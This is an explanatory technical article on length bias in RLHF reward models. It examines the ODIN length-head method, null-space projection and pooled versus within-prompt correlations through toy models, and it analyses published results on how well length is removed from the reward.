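# Length heads in reward models and what they show about how length is encoded

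## How does a reward model score a response, and what does "linearly encoded" mean?

A reward model is a language model trained on human or AI preferences to rate a response to a prompt with a single number, its score. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second language model, the policy, writes responses and is trained to write ones that score well. People cannot judge every response produced during this training, so the reward model stands in for them, and the policy picks up its errors.

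Many reward models make the well-known error of scoring a longer response higher even when it is no better. To fix this, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds a second linear output to the reward model, a length head, which is meant to absorb length during training and which developers discard afterwards. We need to know how the model computes its score to tell whether the success of this remedy would show either that the model holds length as one direction in its internal vectors or that deleting this direction would end the problem.

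### From a preference pair to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the response a judge preferred ("chosen") and the other ("rejected"). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these labels to scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. If r_c is the score of the chosen response and r_r that of the rejected one, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is

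σ(r_c − r_r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

When the two responses in a pair have equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

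The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the loss. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant for each prompt. This matters for measuring length bias.

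The score itself comes from a very simple last step. The transformer reads the prompt and the response and computes a vector for every token. The vector at the last token, the final hidden state h, has about four thousand coordinates in a model of seven billion parameters. The reward head is a linear layer with one weight per coordinate, and it multiplies and adds:

r = w·h.

Some implementations add a constant to the score, but it cancels in the loss. All the non-linear computation happens before w is applied to h. Anything that affects the score, including length, must therefore change h, and that change must have a nonzero component along w.

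### Why length gets into the score

Longer responses win more comparisons than they lose. In the three preference datasets examined in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, and in the test data of *ODIN* it was preferred in 66%. This is partly because a fuller answer often helps more, but annotators may also lean towards longer text, as Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Loose lips sink ships*. A reward model can lower its loss with any feature that predicts the winner, whatever the reason, and length is easy to compute. The ordinary reward model in *ODIN* picked the chosen response in 86.8% of pairs when that response was longer, but in only 39.3% when it was shorter, which is worse than chance. A policy trained on such scores then writes longer responses. On open-ended web questions, Singhal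 and colleagues saw the average response grow from 100 to 230 tokens, and when they compared outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

Length bias is the tendency to score responses by length when quality is held fixed, and it can favor longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested newer reward models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred a correct solution to a school math problem over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 56.2% of the time when it was long-winded.

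### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a reward model "encodes length linearly" may mean any of these:

1. Length is linearly decodable: a weighted sum of the coordinates of h gives the token count.
2. The reward uses it: w has a component along the direction in which h moves as a response gets longer.
3. Its effect on the score is a straight line: every extra token adds (or costs) the same amount.
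4. It can be removed: one can take length out of what the head reads and keep what the score conveyed about quality.

None of them guarantees the next, as a toy model shows. The model has three responses to one prompt, and each response has a hidden state with two coordinates. The first is length in hundreds of tokens, and the second is quality.

| Response | Tokens | h | Score with w = (0, 1) | Score with w = (1, 1) |
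|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| B | 200 | (2, 3) | 3 | 5 |
| C | 300 | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |

Length can be decoded perfectly here by multiplying the first coordinate by 100. With w = (0, 1), the score ignores length and ranks the responses by quality alone. With w = (1, 1), the score also depends on length, and C, the longest and worst response, now scores higher than A. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so finding length in them doesn't show that the reward is biased toward length.

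Suppose the transformer also computes a third coordinate, which is 1 for responses over 250 tokens and 0 for the rest. The hidden states become (1, 2, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 1). Let w be (1, 1, −2). Length now contributes 1 point to A, 2 to B and 3 − 2 = 1 to C. The token count is still decodable from the first coordinate and the reward still uses it, but length's contribution rises and then falls. The head is linear in h but need not be linear in the number of tokens, because h can contain several functions of length.

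Removal needs a method. The usual one is null-space projection, which subtracts from a hidden state its component along a chosen direction. For a vector p of length one,

h_null = h − (p·h)p.

In the two-coordinate model of the table, with p = (1, 0), response C goes from (3, 1) to (3, 1) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 1). The head w = (1, 1) then scores the three responses 2, 3 and 1, which are their quality values. Fein and colleagues use the same formula with two additions: a factor α multiplying the subtracted part, which they set to 1 in nearly all experiments, and a sum over perpendicular directions if there is more than one to remove. Because the reward head is linear, removing length from h at this last layer has the same effect on the score as leaving h alone and replacing the head w with w − (p·w)p.

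In the three-coordinate model, the same operation does not remove the effect of length. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves the flag for long responses in place. The scores become 2, 3 and −1, so a penalty for length replaces the reward.

Projecting out a single direction can fail to remove length bias cleanly even when length has a linear effect on the score. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is length (in hundreds of tokens) plus quality, and the second is quality alone. The three hidden states are then (3, 2), (5, 3) and (4, 1), and a head with w = (1, 0) gives scores of 3, 5 and 4, the same as the biased head in the table. Length can be decoded by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, and at fixed quality every 100 tokens add exactly one point. As a response gets longer, h moves along (1, 0), but projecting out that direction makes every score 0 because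 the head also reads quality from the first coordinate. The direction that decodes length is different: (1, −1), scaled to unit norm. Projecting it out gives scores of 2.5, 4 and 2.5, which is quality plus half of the length effect.

In this simple case, a newly trained head could still recover quality from the second coordinate. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens would also restore the scores 2, 3 and 1, because the slope of reward against length is known and the same everywhere. In practice, researchers estimate the slope on an audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which they test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues stress that such an estimate is specific to both the reward model and the test set. A policy optimised against the corrected reward will produce other responses, called the policy-induced distribution, and the slope may be different on those.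 Researchers who claim to have removed length from a reward therefore need to specify the responses on which the claim holds.

### Counts and classes

Linear decodability is a stronger property than linear separability. Length is linearly separable if a single flat boundary in the hidden space puts long responses on one side and short ones on the other. If the token count is linearly decodable, long and short responses are separable at any cutoff, but separability does not imply decodability. For example, the flag for responses over 250 tokens separates long from short at that cutoff, but it has the same value for 100 tokens as for 200.

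This difference affects how to interpret experiments. Fein and colleagues compared concise correct solutions of about 171 words with verbose ones of about 477 words, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the hidden state. They report its success as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly drawn long response above a randomly drawn short one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 1 on two groups so far apart in length is evidence that they are separable, but leaves open whether a 300-word solution would fall between them in proportion to its length. Testing that requires predicting length itself over the whole range. Both tests should use responses held out from fitting, because in a space of four thousand dimensions a flat boundary can usually split a few hundred points however they are labelled.

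### Which correlation?

Most papers on length bias examine only the score and report its correlation with length. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rank correlation measures only how consistently they rise together. Spearman's version is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, while Kendall's compares the number of response pairs that are in the same order on both quantities with the number in opposite orders. If responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens score 1, 2, 3 and 10, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.89.

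Pearson and rank correlations can both miss a dependence on length. In the three-coordinate model above, length added 1, 2 and 1 points to responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Both correlations between these contributions and length are zero, even though length affects the reward for every response. A correlation near zero is therefore good evidence against a steady preference for longer or shorter responses, but weaker evidence that length has no influence.

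The correlation between length and score also depends on which responses are compared. Pooled correlation takes responses to many prompts together, while within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. For example, a reward model might give scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 to answers of 20, 40 and 60 tokens to a question about a date, and scores of 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 to responses of 400, 420 and 440 tokens to an essay request. Within each prompt, longer responses score lower, and the correlation is −1. The pooled correlation across all six responses is 0.99. Subtracting 4 from every essay score lowers the pooled correlation to −0.09. The Bradley-Terry loss does not change, because it only compares responses to the same prompt, so preference data do not determine the pooled correlation.

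The within-prompt correlation stays at −1 throughout, and it is the one that matters for training. A policy learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, and Lamparth and colleagues note that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimal policy of standard RLHF unchanged. It also doesn't affect best-of-N selection, where a system samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. Singhal and colleagues measured length bias over sets of eight responses to the same prompt and found mean Pearson correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on their three datasets.

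The pooled and within-prompt correlations also diverge in real reward models. Fein and colleagues tried a published correction that estimates the relation between score and length over all responses together and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and its sign was now negative in four of the five models.

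### Probes and trained heads

Correlations describe only the score, so researchers use a probe to find out what information the hidden state contains. A probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted to the hidden states of a model whose weights are left unchanged. Fein and colleagues use a simple one, a difference of means. They run verbose and concise correct solutions through a trained reward model, record the final hidden state of each, subtract the concise group's average from the verbose group's, and scale the result to unit norm. This gives the p in their projection. Because the reward model is frozen, any information that a successful probe detects was already in the hidden states. The reward head doesn't necessarily use that information, as the head w = (0, 1) in the table showed.

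Like a linear probe, a length head is a set of weights that multiplies the final hidden state, but it is trained differently. *ODIN* trains its two heads together with the whole transformer. The length head's error changes the layers below it as well as its own weights, so over thousands of training examples those layers can learn to represent length in whatever form lets a linear head predict it best. The head's accuracy therefore describes the model after that training, unlike a probe's accuracy, which describes a model that the probe left unchanged.

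## How does a length head work, and how much length does it take out of the score?

The remedy in *ODIN* changes the architecture of an ordinary reward model only in its last layer. That layer now has two rows of weights, W_Q and W_L, which multiply the same final hidden state:

r_Q = W_Q·h and r_L = W_L·h.

W_Q is the quality head and W_L is the length head. They share the entire transformer, so the length head adds only about four thousand weights to a model of seven billion. (Shen and colleagues had earlier used a separate, smaller reward model to capture the length bias.) After training, only the quality head's output, r_Q, is used as the reward. How much length still affects r_Q depends on how training divides the score between the two heads.

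### Why the ranking loss is not enough

During training the model adds the two scores, s = r_Q + r_L, and the sum takes the place of the single score in the Bradley-Terry loss:

ranking loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected).

This loss alone does not determine how the score is split between the two heads. The sum equals (W_Q + W_L)·h, so adding any vector to W_Q and subtracting it from W_L leaves every prediction unchanged. In the previous section's two-coordinate toy model, where h held length and quality, the heads W_Q = (0, 1) and W_L = (1, 0) give the same sums as W_Q = (1, 1) and W_L = (0, 0), even though the second quality head is identical to the biased head.

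The preference labels alone don't determine how to split the score between length and quality. *ODIN* cites a result on generative models by Locatello and colleagues (2019), which shows that no unsupervised method can learn to separate such factors without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Length is easy to supervise because anyone can count tokens. Quality can't be counted this way, so the quality head has to learn from whatever the length head leaves unexplained.

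A small calculation shows how that works. Suppose the length head already tracks length and gives the longer response in every pair a lead of 0.66 points. By itself, this lead predicts that the longer response wins 66% of the time, which is the rate in the test data of *ODIN*. Now take two pairs in which the quality head favors the chosen response by 1 point:

- If the chosen response is the longer one, the total gap is 1.66 points and the model predicts the right winner with probability 0.84.
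- If the chosen response is the shorter one, the total gap is 0.34 points and the probability is 0.58.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 minus this probability, which is 0.42 for the pair that the shorter response won and 0.16 for the other. The quality head therefore gets a gradient 2.6 times as large from the first pair. In a single-head model, the same weights would have to account for length and for everything else.

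### The length loss

To make the length head track length, *ODIN* adds a second term:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L).

L is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L is an exact linear function of L and r_Q has no linear relation to L. The two scores are then also uncorrelated with each other, which *ODIN* treats as a sign that the heads have not adapted to one another just to lower the ranking loss.

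Without the absolute value, the quality head could lower the loss further by scoring short responses higher, until its correlation with length reached −1. The length head's term has no absolute value around it, so the head can only learn to give longer responses higher scores. This suits data in which longer responses usually win. If annotators preferred concise answers, the length head's output would still have to rise with the token count, and training could at best limit the harm to the ranking by keeping that output's contribution small.

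Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, so r_L doesn't have to equal the token count. A head that gives 0.01 points per token satisfies the length loss just as well as one that gives 5. The ranking loss sets the number of points per token, based on how well length predicts the winner.

The loss needs a whole batch because a correlation can only be computed over a set of responses. *ODIN* uses batches of 128 on eight GPUs, or 16 examples per GPU if split evenly, which is too few. For two unrelated quantities, a correlation over n examples has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.26 for 16 examples and 0.09 for 128. Each GPU therefore collects the scores and lengths from all the others before it computes the correlation, and passes gradients back only through its own scores. The gradients are still correct because the transformer scores each response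 independently of the rest of the batch. Even with 128 examples, a quality score unrelated to length would show an absolute correlation of about 0.07 on average, and *ODIN* notes that perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve on batches.

A more basic difficulty is that making a head's scores uncorrelated with length is not the same as making it ignore length. In the toy model, the three responses had 100, 200 and 300 tokens and quality values of 2, 3 and 1, so quality itself has a correlation of −0.5 with length. A head that scored quality perfectly would therefore incur a penalty of 0.5. The head W_Q = (0.5, 1) incurs no penalty, because its scores of 2.5, 4 and 2.5 are uncorrelated with length, even though it adds half a point for every 100 tokens.

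In human preference data, the sign is usually the opposite. Fuller answers are often better, and the length loss then pushes the quality head to penalize their length and score them too low. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, list this as a limitation of their method, which also drives a correlation towards zero. They doubt that the right correlation between human preference and length is exactly zero, because people often favor detailed explanations and some prompts ask for a long answer.

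The data may not contain the information needed to split the score correctly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that, in the extreme case where quality and a surface feature such as length are perfectly correlated, ordinary preference training cannot reveal whether the feature affects the label. A length head trained on such data would still track length perfectly, but the data could not determine how much of the score it should receive. Liu and colleagues describe the decorrelation in *ODIN* as necessary for preferences that do not depend on length, but the toy model shows that it is not sufficient.

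### Perpendicular heads of fixed size

The third term is the orthogonality loss,

orthogonality loss = |W_Q·W_L|,

which is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. *ODIN* reasons that the ranking loss and the length loss will make the transformer align its representation of quality with W_Q and its representation of length with W_L. If those two directions are perpendicular, quality and length should end up in separate parts of the hidden space. The weights alone cannot guarantee this, since two perpendicular heads still give identical scores whenever the coordinates they read always move together.

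Shrinking W_Q to zero satisfies both penalties in an unintended way. The quality score becomes zero for every response, so it has no correlation with length, and the dot product W_Q·W_L is also zero. The length head would then have to do all the ranking. This would make a poor reward model, even though always picking the longer response is right in 66% of the test pairs, not far below the 70.1% for the ordinary reward model in *ODIN*. Partial shrinking also lowers the orthogonality loss, since halving both weight vectors cuts it to a quarter without changing the angle between them.

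To prevent this, *ODIN* applies weight normalization to both heads before computing any of the losses. Weight normalization (Salimans and Kingma, 2016) represents a weight vector as a unit direction vector multiplied by a separate scale. If the scale is fixed at 1, W_Q cannot shrink to zero, and the orthogonality loss becomes the absolute cosine of the angle between the heads, which only a change of direction can lower. Salimans and Kingma train the scale along with the direction, but *ODIN* does not specify whether it does the same. If the scale is trained, the ranking loss keeps the quality head from shrinking to zero, because a model without a quality head correctly identifies fewer of the preferred responses.

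### The full loss and the training run

Put together, the loss for a batch is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss on the chosen responses) + λ_L · (length loss on the rejected responses) + λ_O · (orthogonality loss).

*ODIN* sets λ_L = λ_O = 1 and reports that this worked reasonably well without much tuning. It computes the length loss separately for the chosen and rejected responses in each batch, which affects what the method can remove.

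The reward model started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama, with a randomly initialized last layer. It was trained on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote and ranked. A prompt with k ranked responses yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six. *ODIN* dropped non-English text, which left 22,065 training pairs. Three passes over them in batches of 128 come to only about 520 weight updates.

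Those updates changed every parameter of the model, because *ODIN* froze no layers and used no adapters, the small add-on matrices that many developers train in place of the full weights. The test results therefore come from a transformer that the length loss had changed.

The single-head model used for comparison had the same starting point and the same data. *ODIN* tried three learning rates for each design and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy. Because models were selected for accuracy, the two-head model had no unfair advantage in reaching a low correlation with length.

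### Correlation and accuracy on the test set

On OpenAssistant test data, *ODIN* measured how the reward correlates with length and how often it ranks the chosen response first. For the two-head models, the reward is r_Q alone.

| Reward model | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.451 | 0.422 | 0.338 | 70.1% |
| Two heads, length loss only | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 70.1% |
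| Two heads, length and orthogonality loss | −0.03 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 69.2% |

A linear fit on length accounts for 20% of the variance in the score for the single head and 0.1% for the full method (the squared Pearson correlations). According to the published abstract, the approach "eliminates the reward correlation with length", where an earlier version had "almost eliminates".

The length loss accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the score's correlation with length. Adding the orthogonality loss changes the correlations by a few hundredths and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and *ODIN* gives no error bars or repeated runs to show whether either change is more than chance. It keeps the orthogonality loss mainly because the policies trained with it performed better.

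The rank correlations are more informative, because no part of the loss targets them. *ODIN* trains against Pearson correlation only, yet Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients fall to about zero as well. The quality head has thus not traded a straight-line preference for a curved one that still rises steadily with length. It could still favor medium lengths over both extremes, as the three-coordinate toy model did. (For the single head, Kendall's coefficient is larger than Spearman's, which is unusual, and the two columns may have been swapped. Nothing here depends on it.)

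*ODIN* reports these correlations for the quality head but not the length head's own correlation with the token count, which training pushed towards 1. That unreported correlation is the relevant one for judging whether length is linearly decodable from the final hidden state. It cannot be inferred from the quality head's result, because the term |ρ(r_Q, L)| can bring r_Q's correlation down to zero even if r_L tracks length badly.

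### How often the longer response still wins

*ODIN* also splits the test pairs by whether the chosen response was the longer or the shorter one. The single head was 86.8% accurate when the chosen response was longer and 39.3% accurate when it was shorter. With the full two-head method, these accuracies became 82.4% and 45.4%. The gap between the groups shrank from 47.5 points to 37, a much smaller change than the fall in correlation from 0.45 to about zero.

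These accuracies also show how often each model picks the longer response, a figure that *ODIN* does not give but that follows by arithmetic. A model picks the longer response when it is right about a pair in which the longer one was chosen, or wrong about a pair in which the shorter one was. The longer response was chosen in 66% of pairs, so:

- single head: 0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × (1 − 0.393) ≈ 0.78
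- quality head: 0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × (1 − 0.454) ≈ 0.73

Human labelers preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. The single head scores the longer response higher in 78% of pairs, and the quality head does so in 73%. The calculation ignores pairs of equal length. The same inputs imply overall accuracies of 70.6% and 69.8% for the two heads, each about half a percentage point above the reported figure, so rounding or ties cannot have distorted the result much.

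In pairs of responses to the same prompt, the quality head scores the longer response higher 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its ranking within pairs were unrelated to length. Kendall's coefficient within pairs is the share in which the longer response scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. It is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 for the quality head and 0.56 for the single head. When all responses are pooled, the coefficient is 0.008 for the quality head and 0.422 for the single head. The two-head method therefore removed practically all of the association between length and score across all responses, but less than a fifth of it within pairs.

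It is harder to tell how much of the remainder is bias. If longer responses were usually better, a good judge of quality would also pick them more than half of the time. It could even pick them more often than the labels do, because random mistakes by annotators pull the labels towards an even split. For example, if annotators mislabelled 15% of pairs regardless of length, a perfect judge would pick the longer response in 73% of pairs where the labels pick it in 66%, since 0.73 × 0.85 + 0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 0.66. Quality alone could therefore, in principle, explain the quality head's 73%. But that figure does rule out reading the near-zero correlation as evidence that the reward no longer ranks longer responses higher.

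### A zero correlation in which the longer response always wins

A case with two prompts shows how both findings can hold at once.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3.00 |
| A | 100 | 4.00 |
| B | 400 | 2.86 |
| B | 450 | 3.86 |

The longer response scores one point higher on both prompts, so the within-prompt correlation is 1. The pooled correlation is 0.003, which is effectively zero.

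It comes out at zero because the pooled covariance is the sum of a part within prompts and a part between them. Within each prompt, the longer response is 25 tokens and 0.5 points above the prompt's average, and the shorter one is below it by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations for each response and adding over all four gives +50. Between prompts, the prompt with the longer answers averages 175 tokens above the overall average but 0.07 points below it, and the other prompt is the reverse, so the same sum is −49. This small score difference between prompts is enough to almost exactly cancel the strong preference for length within them, because the two prompts differ in length far more than the two responses to either of them.

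Training against the pooled correlation leads towards this kind of solution. Suppose prompt B's scores start at 3 and 4, the same as prompt A's. The pooled correlation is then 0.14. The first gradient step to reduce it raises both of A's scores by the same amount and lowers both of B's by the same amount, so the one-point gaps don't change. Later steps would also narrow the gaps a little, but if the longer responses are the chosen ones, narrowing the gaps increases the ranking loss. The shift between prompts doesn't affect that loss, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. Since the model's input includes the prompt, it can learn to lower the scores on questions that call for long answers without losing ranking accuracy.

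The loss in *ODIN* makes such a solution even easier to reach. As written, the formula computes one correlation over the chosen responses in a batch and another over the rejected ones. Neither correlation compares a chosen response with the rejected response from the same pair, and each compares answers to different prompts unless the batch contains several pairs from one prompt. Suppose the longer response is always the chosen one, and the quality head gives every chosen response 4 points and every rejected response 3. The scores do not vary within either group, so they cannot rise with length there, and the penalty has nothing to correct.

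The evaluation has the same problem. With 1,000 prompts and two responses to each, a pooled Kendall coefficient is based on 1,999,000 pairs of responses, only 1,000 of which share a prompt. The coefficient of 0.008 in *ODIN* therefore almost entirely reflects comparisons between responses to different prompts, which don't occur in policy training.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a general version of this problem. They measure how much a reward relies on features such as length by fitting the reward with a weighted sum of those features on the audit distribution. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt changes the fitted weights, so they also define a centred version of the measure that such constants do not affect. *ODIN* does not report a within-prompt correlation, and the accuracies on its split test set are the closest substitute.

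The results in *ODIN* fit the pattern expected from the example. The association between length and quality score is near zero when all answers are pooled, but clear within pairs. For covariances, this combination is possible only if prompts with longer answers receive lower quality scores on average. Nothing proves, however, that the pattern arose in the same way as in the example.

### What happened when others retrained it

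Zhao and colleagues retrained the two-head design as a baseline for their own method and reported accuracy for the same two groups of pairs. They used 30,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic, and started from two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The chosen response was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs. The last column of the table is calculated in the same way as above.

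| Reward model | Correct when chosen is longer | Correct when chosen is shorter | Overall accuracy | Picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, single head (*ODIN*) | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% | 78% (labels: 66%) |
| Vicuna-7B, two heads (*ODIN*) | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single head (Zhao) | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 65% (labels: 58%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two heads (Zhao) | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 63% |
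| Gemma2-9B, single head (Zhao) | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 69% (labels: 58%) |
| Gemma2-9B, two heads (Zhao) | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63% |

On both models, the quality head picks the longer response less often than a single head does, by 2 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6 on Gemma2-9B. Its rate is still about 5 points above the rate in the labels. Overall accuracy does not fall, and on Gemma2-9B it rises by 1.4 points.

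Zhao and colleagues' own method, which fits a curve to the relation between length and reward, picked the longer response in only 57% and 54% of pairs by the same arithmetic. Its overall accuracies of 69.8% and 67.3% were within half a percentage point of the two-head model's. So at least on these data, a method could remove more of a reward model's preference for longer responses than the length head did, and the model would still predict the labels about as well.

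Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to a prompt, which directly tests the ranking within prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, the selected responses averaged 148 tokens under the single head and 115 under the quality head. With Gemma2-9B, the average fell only from 179 to 168. The length head therefore reduces the preference for longer responses within prompts, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the model. How much of the preference remains is unclear without the average length of all eight candidates, which is the length to expect if selection ignored length.

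They measured the quality of the selected responses with length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval. On this benchmark, GPT-4 compares each response with a reference answer, and a regression then adjusts for the difference in length. The reference answers here came from the fine-tuned model before any preference training. The win rate rose from 68.3% to 71.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.9% to 63.5% on Gemma2-9B.

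Zhao and colleagues trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. They relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model and trained a policy on the new labels. Compared with the single head's labels, the quality head's labels raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 on Gemma2-9B. The policies' responses became 4% shorter on Qwen2.5-7B and 20% shorter on Gemma2-9B.

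Liu and colleagues found a far larger effect with Gemma-2-9b-it. They sampled five responses to each prompt from the policy, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Responses averaged 2,416 characters with the ordinary reward model and 1,559 with the two-head model. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 48.3%, while the unadjusted win rate fell from 41.1% to 37.1%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the average rose from 7.27 to 8.39. The re-run was not fully independent, because *ODIN*'s first author, Lichang Chen, was also an author of this paper.

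Some of this difference may have nothing to do with length, because Liu and colleagues' ordinary reward model compares two responses side by side and picks the better one, whereas the design in *ODIN* scores one response at a time. Liu and colleagues also report no accuracy or length correlation for the two-head reward model, so their results show that responses were shorter and apparently better, but not how much the score still depended on length.

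## Does a working length head show that length was already encoded linearly?

It is easy to read the results in *ODIN* as a discovery about ordinary reward models. If one linear head can absorb length, then length must have been a direction in the final hidden state all along. *ODIN* does not claim this. It reports on the model it trained, and it justifies the second head by noting that a pretrained language model has "enough capacity" to separate the two signals, which is a point about what the model can learn. The inference is tempting all the same, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

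1. After training, the output of the length head, a single weighted sum of the coordinates of h, closely follows the token count.
2. A linear head can only add up what h already contains, so length is linearly decodable from h.
3. Training took only about 520 updates and started from a capable language model. That is too little to create a new representation, so an ordinary reward model must also encode length linearly.
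4. The quality head is perpendicular to the length head, its scores barely correlate with length, and it ranks responses about as well as a single head. Length and quality therefore occupy separate directions.
5. Discarding the length head removes length from the reward and leaves quality.

The first claim is plausible, though *ODIN* gives no figure for it. The second follows from the first, but only for the model produced by two-head training. Any conclusion about ordinary reward models depends on the third claim.

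### A direction that training can build

For each response in a batch, the length head's term in the length loss pushes the hidden state along W_L by an amount proportional to

z_L − ρ·z_r.

z_L is the token count and z_r is the head's current output, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is their correlation. Since W_L starts out random, ρ starts near zero and the push is roughly z_L. This moves the hidden states of long responses forward along W_L and those of short responses backward. Because all responses share the weights being updated, this separation is possible only to the extent that the transformer can compute length from the text. If it can, training turns a direction that was initially unrelated to length into a length direction.

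Gradient descent can in principle make any quantity that the network can compute from the text linear at the last layer, including the token count, its logarithm, its square and the number of commas. For example, suppose the layer below the last one represents length as a position on a circle, with responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The best-fitting linear readout gives 150, 150, 350 and 350 tokens. One more non-linear layer can turn the position on the circle into an exact count, and training favors that change because it lowers the length loss. A linear head would then track length perfectly, even though the model did not encode length linearly before.

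Networks trained to predict numbers do build such directions. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a linear last layer on tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph. With weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the final feature vectors collapsed into a space with one dimension per target, which is a line for a single target such as age. The vectors did not collapse when the networks were trained without weight decay.

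Any network that predicts a number well through a linear last layer must have that number linearly decodable just before it, so earlier layers are more informative. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found the same collapse in several of the layers nearest the output, where a linear readout predicted the target almost as well as the whole network did. In one dataset, the targets were ten arbitrary numbers per input, which came from a small network with random weights and hidden layers only two units wide. A ten-layer network trained on these targets compressed its upper-layer features into two dimensions, though it can't have encoded that random function before training.

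These experiments show that gradient descent can produce a collapse, but the conditions were very different from those in *ODIN*. The networks started from random weights and made between 100 and 1,000 passes over their data in most of the experiments, and Rangamani and Unal saw the collapse only after the losses had levelled off. *ODIN*'s two-head reward model started from a pretrained model and made only three passes, and its hidden state also had to support ranking responses, so a complete collapse is unlikely there.

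*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) compares the hidden states of five sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, before and after fine-tuning on classification tasks. Its method groups examples into clusters that each contain a single label and do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, the labels are linearly separable. On the task of classifying what a preposition does in its sentence, the hidden states of the smallest model, which has two layers, formed 402 clusters before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards, one for each label, so fine-tuning had made the labels linearly separable. Yet a small non-linear classifier fitted to the same hidden states was 74.1% accurate before fine-tuning and 74.4% after, so nearly all the information it could use was there from the start.

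However, in BERT-base, the largest of the five models with 110 million parameters, labels in four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the clusters of labels further apart but largely kept their relative positions. *DirectProbe* (2021), an earlier paper by the same authors, also found that fine-tuning pushed the clusters in BERT-base apart. A reward model with seven billion parameters is far larger, so length may well have been close to linear in it before the length loss was applied. But the comparison is loose, because separating classes is easier than predicting a count.

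The single-head model in *ODIN* provides a little direct evidence. Its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h and has a correlation of 0.451 with length, so it accounts for 20% of the variance in length. At least that much of the variance is therefore linearly decodable in an ordinary reward model trained without a length loss. The best weighted sum could predict length much better, but we can't determine how much better from a score trained to rank responses.

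### Perpendicular weights, correlated scores

The claim that length and quality occupy separate directions relies partly on the angle between the two heads. That angle does not determine how their scores relate. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of the two scores is

Cov(r_Q, r_L) = W_Q Σ W_Lᵀ.

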